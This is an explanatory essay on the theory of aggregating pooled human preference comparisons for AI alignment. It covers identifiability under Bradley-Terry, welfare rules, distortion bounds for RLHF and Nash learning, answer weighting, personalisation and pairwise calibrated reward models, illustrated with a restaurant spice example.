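The average gain is the same in P and Q because the taste-weight model links answers about large and small differences in spice. Without such a link, the same answers can be consistent with different average gains. Suppose 61.7% of people choose A over B. Under Bradley-Terry, everyone might gain 0.48 from A, or 70% might gain 2 while 30% lose 8, since 0.7 × σ(2) + 0.3 × σ(−8) is also 61.7%. In the second case, the average gain from A is 1.4 − 2.4 = −1.0, so B is the better choice.

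The loss from following pooled answers can be arbitrarily large. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% gain 1 from an option and 30% lose M. However large M is, at least 51.2% of answers favour the option, because the 70% who gain supply that many on their own. A reward model fitted to these answers therefore recommends the option even if it is disastrous for the other 30%.

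Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If there are at least two options and two types, and choice probabilities vary continuously with scores, no method can reliably learn from anonymous answers how the options rank by average reward. Here "reliably" means only doing better than chance by some fixed margin for every population. The example with A and B shows why this is impossible for two options. Both populations produce the same data, so a method must recommend A with the same probability q in each. It is right with probability q in one and 1 − q in the other, and these can't both be above one half.

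The proposition is consistent with the first case because it lets each type give each option any score, while the taste-weight model makes scores proportional to known features. Suppose A is spicier than B by 1 and only spice matters. The two populations that give 61.7% have taste weights of 0.48 for everyone, or 2 for 70% of people and −8 for 30%. If the manager also asks about dishes that differ in spiciness by only 0.1, the spicier dish gets 51.2% in the first population and 47.8% in the second. As before, the manager can infer the average taste weight from the percentages for small differences. About 900 answers would make the gap between 51.2% and 47.8% twice its standard error, but the conclusion depends on scores being proportional to spiciness and on the logistic formula holding for dishes that are almost alike.

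Aouad and colleagues instead assume that people's scores are spread symmetrically around the average, as in a bell curve. The option with the higher average score then always wins a majority, because equal averages would split the answers evenly and raising one option's average raises its share above one half. Their method therefore fits scores to match which option the majority prefers in each pair and ignores the size of the majority. In simulations with personas modelled on real people, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8% of comparisons, even though the researchers did not make the personas' scores symmetric.

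Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many developers already replace split votes with the majority's label before fitting a reward model, which discards the size of the majority. This would be justified if preferences were distributed symmetrically, but they aren't in the cases where it does the most damage. If 70% of people gain a little from an option and 30% lose a lot, the majority favours it even though it leaves people worse off on average.

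### Which ways of combining scores are well defined?

Shirali and colleagues' argument for using the average doesn't depend on whether anyone can estimate it. Adding a constant to all the scores of one type leaves the data unchanged, so they argue that a sensible way of combining scores should not depend on such constants.

Serving the worst-off depends on the constants added to visitors' scores. Suppose visitors in P who like spice score the milder dish 0 and the spicier dish 2, and those who dislike spice score them 0 and −2. The lowest scores are 0 for the milder dish and −2 for the spicier one, so a max-min rule, which makes the lowest score as high as possible, picks the milder dish. Adding 5 to both scores of the visitors who dislike spice doesn't change their choices, but it raises the spicier dish's lowest score to 2. The milder dish's lowest score is still 0, so the rule now picks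 the spicier dish.

The proof considers any function f that takes all types' scores for an option and returns one overall score:

1. The ranking by f must stay the same whatever constants one adds to the types' scores.
2. With enough different options, this means that the effect on f of changing the scores from r₁ to r₂ can depend only on the difference r₂ − r₁.
3. The effect of two changes together is then the sum of their separate effects. If f is also continuous or monotone, it must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the types' scores plus a constant.

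Step 2 is slightly too strong, because the exponential of a weighted sum isn't affine but would pass the test in step 1. It ranks options in the same order as the weighted sum, though, so the same option wins. The result excludes max-min and Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's scores together.

The proof doesn't determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues favour weighting people equally, but they acknowledge that the choice is a social and political question and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) support weighted sums by citing John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. It says that if a society's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and the society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then it maximises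 a weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights either.

Defenders of other rules have at least two replies. One is to use regret, as Chidambaram and colleagues do. They minimise the largest regret of any type, measured against a language model trained for that type alone. MaxMin-RLHF has to compare levels of reward between groups to find the worst-off one, whereas regret is the difference between two of a single type's scores, so any constant added to that type's scores cancels. The proof also doesn't cover regret, because it applies only to rules that judge an option by people's scores for that option and ignore the alternatives.

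The other reply is to measure everyone's welfare from a common baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues use each person's gain over choosing at random between the two options, which also removes the constants. They can then maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, and protecting the worst-off person is a special case. The objection to max-min therefore applies only when it is used without a baseline. But choosing the baseline is a moral decision, because someone who was already badly served at the baseline gets no extra consideration for it.

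All of these rules compare the sizes of different people's gains and losses. Under Bradley-Terry, a score difference measures how consistently someone chooses. Treating it as a measure of how much they care assumes that people with the same amount at stake make mistakes equally often. Suppose the visitors in P who dislike spice are more careless than the others, so that their log-odds of −2 reflect a loss of 4. The average gain from the spicier dish is then 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, so the milder dish is better on average. Even the average is therefore well defined only if everyone's scores use the same unit, which choices alone can't establish.

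### How much can the missing information cost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad a method's choice can be when it can't always find the best option. The measure, called distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility that the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the highest average utility, while one with a distortion of 2 can lose half of it. The paper assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β is the same for everyone and a higher β means more consistent choices.

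If each person answers one two-way question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

β/2 × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited data. The proof uses a population that hides its best option. For example, let β be 5 and suppose 19.9% of people have utility 1 for option A and 0 for everything else, while the others have utility 0 for A and 0.1 for everything else. The minority feels much more strongly, but the logistic curve flattens, so the two groups' answers balance and every pair splits evenly. Nothing in the data distinguishes A from the other options, yet its average utility is 0.199 and theirs is 0.080. With many options, a method is unlikely to pick A, and it then achieves only about 40% of what was possible.

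Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. It looks for a distribution over replies that no other distribution beats in pairwise comparisons, much as a player in a game looks for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The proof needs one fact about the logistic curve. Let L be its slope at zero, ¼, and let ℓ be its average slope between 0 and β, which is (σ(β) − ½)/β. For any two options,

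P(x over y) − ½ ≤ β(L × average utility of x − ℓ × average utility of y).

When x is the Nash solution and y is the best distribution, x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, so the left side is at least zero. The best average utility is therefore at most L/ℓ times the Nash solution's, and L/ℓ equals the expression above.

A single reward model offers weaker guarantees. Without a penalty for straying from the original language model, RLHF selects the reply with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of this approach is at most the square of the distortion that no method can avoid.

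| β | Unavoidable distortion, matched by Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When the language model must stay close to the original, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it can be unlimited if the two replies in a comparison are not drawn independently. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

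These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. In the example where 70% gain 2 and 30% lose 8, setting β to 8 and giving each group's less-liked option a utility of 0 makes the average utilities 0.175 for A and 0.3 for B. Siding with the majority then gives a distortion of 1.7, compared with an unavoidable worst case of 4.0 for that β. The figures also assume that everyone's utilities have the same range, which fixes how one person's gains and losses compare with another's. If people answer more than one question, the lower bound no longer applies to every method, because a method could use the links between a person's answers to find the hidden option.

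### Pooled data count answers

The calculations so far treat each answer as coming from a different person. In a truly unlabelled pool, one person who answers a hundred times looks like a hundred people. If type k makes up a share s_k of the population and its members give n_k answers each on average, its share of the answers is

w_k = s_k n_k / (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂ + …).

The mixing weights that an analyst recovers are these shares of answers, even when the data identify the mixture perfectly.

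In P, suppose each visitor who dislikes spice fills in three slips for every two filled in by a visitor who likes it. The 40% then supply as many slips as the 60%, and every question splits evenly. The manager would estimate an average gain of zero from the spicier dish, although the average over visitors is still 0.4. Conversely, if 10% of visitors answer half as often as the rest, they supply only 5.3% of the slips. Groups with less free time or less interest in the survey would lose influence this way, and collecting more data by the same method wouldn't restore it.

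If we know which answers came from the same person, we can give each person equal weight instead of each answer, for example by weighting each answer by one divided by the number of answers that person gave. EM-DPO already counts people equally when it sets the types' shares, but an annotator with a hundred answers still counts a hundred times when it refits a type's language model. This does little harm if everyone of a type has the same preferences, but if their preferences differ, the annotators who gave the most answers can dominate the type.

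Visitors can also manipulate a count of answers. With 600 slips for soup and 400 for salad, one visitor could give salad a majority by adding 201 slips, and the manager couldn't distinguish this from 201 new visitors. Allowing one slip per visitor prevents this, but visitors can also exaggerate their preferences. Someone who slightly prefers soup and would normally choose it 60% of the time could choose it every time. Under Bradley-Terry, this looks like an enormous preference, so a rule based on average scores would give that visitor far more influence.

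Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. One is a random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows their preferences. Another takes a vote on each question and counts only which option each person prefers, so exaggerating has no effect. They also show that pooled RLHF works like a random dictatorship if annotators make no errors and each annotator's share of the labels is the same on every question. But submitting more labels then raises a person's chance of being picked, so they would still gain by doing so. These rules also ignore how strongly people feel, so they may choose an option that most people slightly prefer and a few find intolerable.

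### Serving each user differently

A system that can give different people different replies doesn't have to find one compromise. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally common types of people and two replies, where each type values only one reply and the two types value different ones. Giving everyone the same reply yields an average utility of ½, while giving each person their preferred reply yields 1.

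Even when the system knows which types exist, it still has to estimate which type a new user is. Before the user has answered anything, the best estimate is each type's share of the population, but a pool gives each type's share of the answers. Once the user has given at least one answer, the system can update the estimate with the formula EM-DPO uses to compute responsibilities.

In P, serving every new visitor the spicier dish gives an average gain of 0.4. If the manager first asks each visitor to choose between two dishes that differ in spiciness by 2, and serves the dish they choose, the average gain rises to 0.96. Knowing everyone's type would raise it to 1.2. In Q, knowing everyone's type gives 0.4, the same as serving everyone the spicier dish. Personalisation could therefore triple the average gain or add nothing, and pooled two-way choices can't show which.

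A manager who wrongly assumes Q would also misread the visitor's answer. In Q, someone who picks the milder dish is almost certainly indifferent, so serving them the spicier one does no harm, but in P that person dislikes spice with probability 83%. More answers from the same visitor would eventually correct the mistake, but a system that starts from the wrong types may serve many people badly before then.

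Brodkey and colleagues use known groups in place of hidden types. A user can belong to several groups, such as people who chose a certain setting and people who wrote a certain kind of instruction. From one comparison per user, their algorithm learns one policy that approaches the best possible distortion bound in every group. The data needed grow only logarithmically with the number of groups, but a group half as common needs a sample twice as large. The guarantee improves when a group's members agree, and the distortion approaches 1 if nearly all of them share a favourite reply that the system is free to give.

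The researchers tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups. But the method requires each user's group memberships during both training and use, and it protects only the groups that have been specified. If those groups provide no information about preferences, the worst-case bound is no better than before.

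### Deciding without resolving the ambiguity

The most cautious response is to act only when every population that fits the data recommends the same action. In the 60/40 example, this is enough for a manager who wants the highest average score and accepts the taste-weight model. Without features, the manager needs some limit on how much any one person can gain or lose. Under Bradley-Terry, one can calculate how large a majority must be before every compatible population has a positive average gain:

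| Largest possible gain or loss for one person | Majority that settles the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 52.7% |
| 4 | 60.0% |
| 8 | 70.6% |

A 61.7% majority is therefore decisive if nobody can gain or lose more than 4, but not if the limit is 8.

If the populations disagree and the manager must still choose, the manager can minimise the largest regret over all of them, where regret is the difference in average gain between the better option and the chosen one. Charles Manski and Jörg Stoye studied this approach for choosing treatments when the data only partly identify their effects. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) derives a rule of this kind that compares the midpoint of the possible range with a threshold. For a choice between A and B, the rule is to pick A if the midpoint of its possible average gains is above zero.

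| Limits on one person's gain or loss from A | Possible average gain with a 61.7% majority | Choice with the smallest worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| Gain up to 8, loss up to 8 | −1.0 to 3.7 | A |
| Gain up to 2, loss up to 8 | −1.0 to 0.7 | B |

With equal limits on gains and losses, this rule always picks the option the majority prefers. It can pick the minority's preferred option when people may have much more to lose than to gain, as when a reply is mildly amusing to most people and deeply offensive to some. The data are the same in both rows, so the decision depends on a judgment about how much people could gain or lose.

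Another response is to serve a spread of replies instead of a single best one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) accept that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the true mixture. They look instead for any collection of value models that is pairwise calibrated, meaning that for every pair of replies, the weighted share of models preferring one reply matches the share of annotators who prefer it. They prove that finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally hard in general, but that a small one can come close, since a number of models proportional to 1/ε is enough to bring the average squared error down to ε.

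Developers can train a language model on each value model and then show users several replies, let users choose the model that suits them, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight. Calibration preserves disagreement that a single reward model would average away, but it inherits the ambiguity of the data:

- It treats errors as disagreement. When the dishes differ in spiciness by 2, 42.4% of the answers in Q favour the milder dish, so a calibrated collection must give that much weight to value models that prefer it, though nobody in Q does. Choosing a model at random would lower the average gain from 0.4 to 0.23.
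- It may combine preferences in ways that no real person does. In Fishburn's example, one calibrated collection pairs a preference for soup over salad with pasta over rice, and another pairs it with rice over pasta. If users can choose their own model, everyone might find that each available model is wrong about half of what they want.
- It needs to know how people divide on each pair. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, note that usually at most one person labels each comparison, so developers would have to collect more labels or infer the division from similar pairs.

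Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can, with a limited loss of calibration, remove value models that disagree unusually often with the population. This keeps extreme views out of the collection, but it could also exclude a small minority whose preferences are unusual but harmless.

### Collecting links, and what they cost

Sometimes it is better to collect data that resolve the ambiguity, such as repeated answers from the same visitors, which can distinguish P from Q. Developers who can ask only a limited number of questions must also decide whom to ask. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves that choosing questions to maximise the average benefit can serve one subgroup very badly. It analyses an alternative that guarantees each subgroup a minimum benefit and then maximises the average.

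Linking a person's answers together reduces privacy even without names. There are about a million ways to answer 20 questions with two options each, so an unsigned sheet of 20 answers may match only one visitor. Someone who knows a few of that visitor's answers could find the sheet and read the rest. This matters little for soup and salad, but people also ask chatbots about their health, politics and religion.

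The manager can limit the risk by keeping only what the decision requires. To measure persistent disagreement about one pair of dishes, the manager needs only the overall percentage and the number of visitors who gave the same answer twice. A clerk could compare each visitor's two slips, record "same" or "different", and throw the slips away. Recovering the types takes at least three linked answers per person, and personalisation requires a record that stays attached to the user. The privacy risk therefore rises with the amount of information the system needs about each person.
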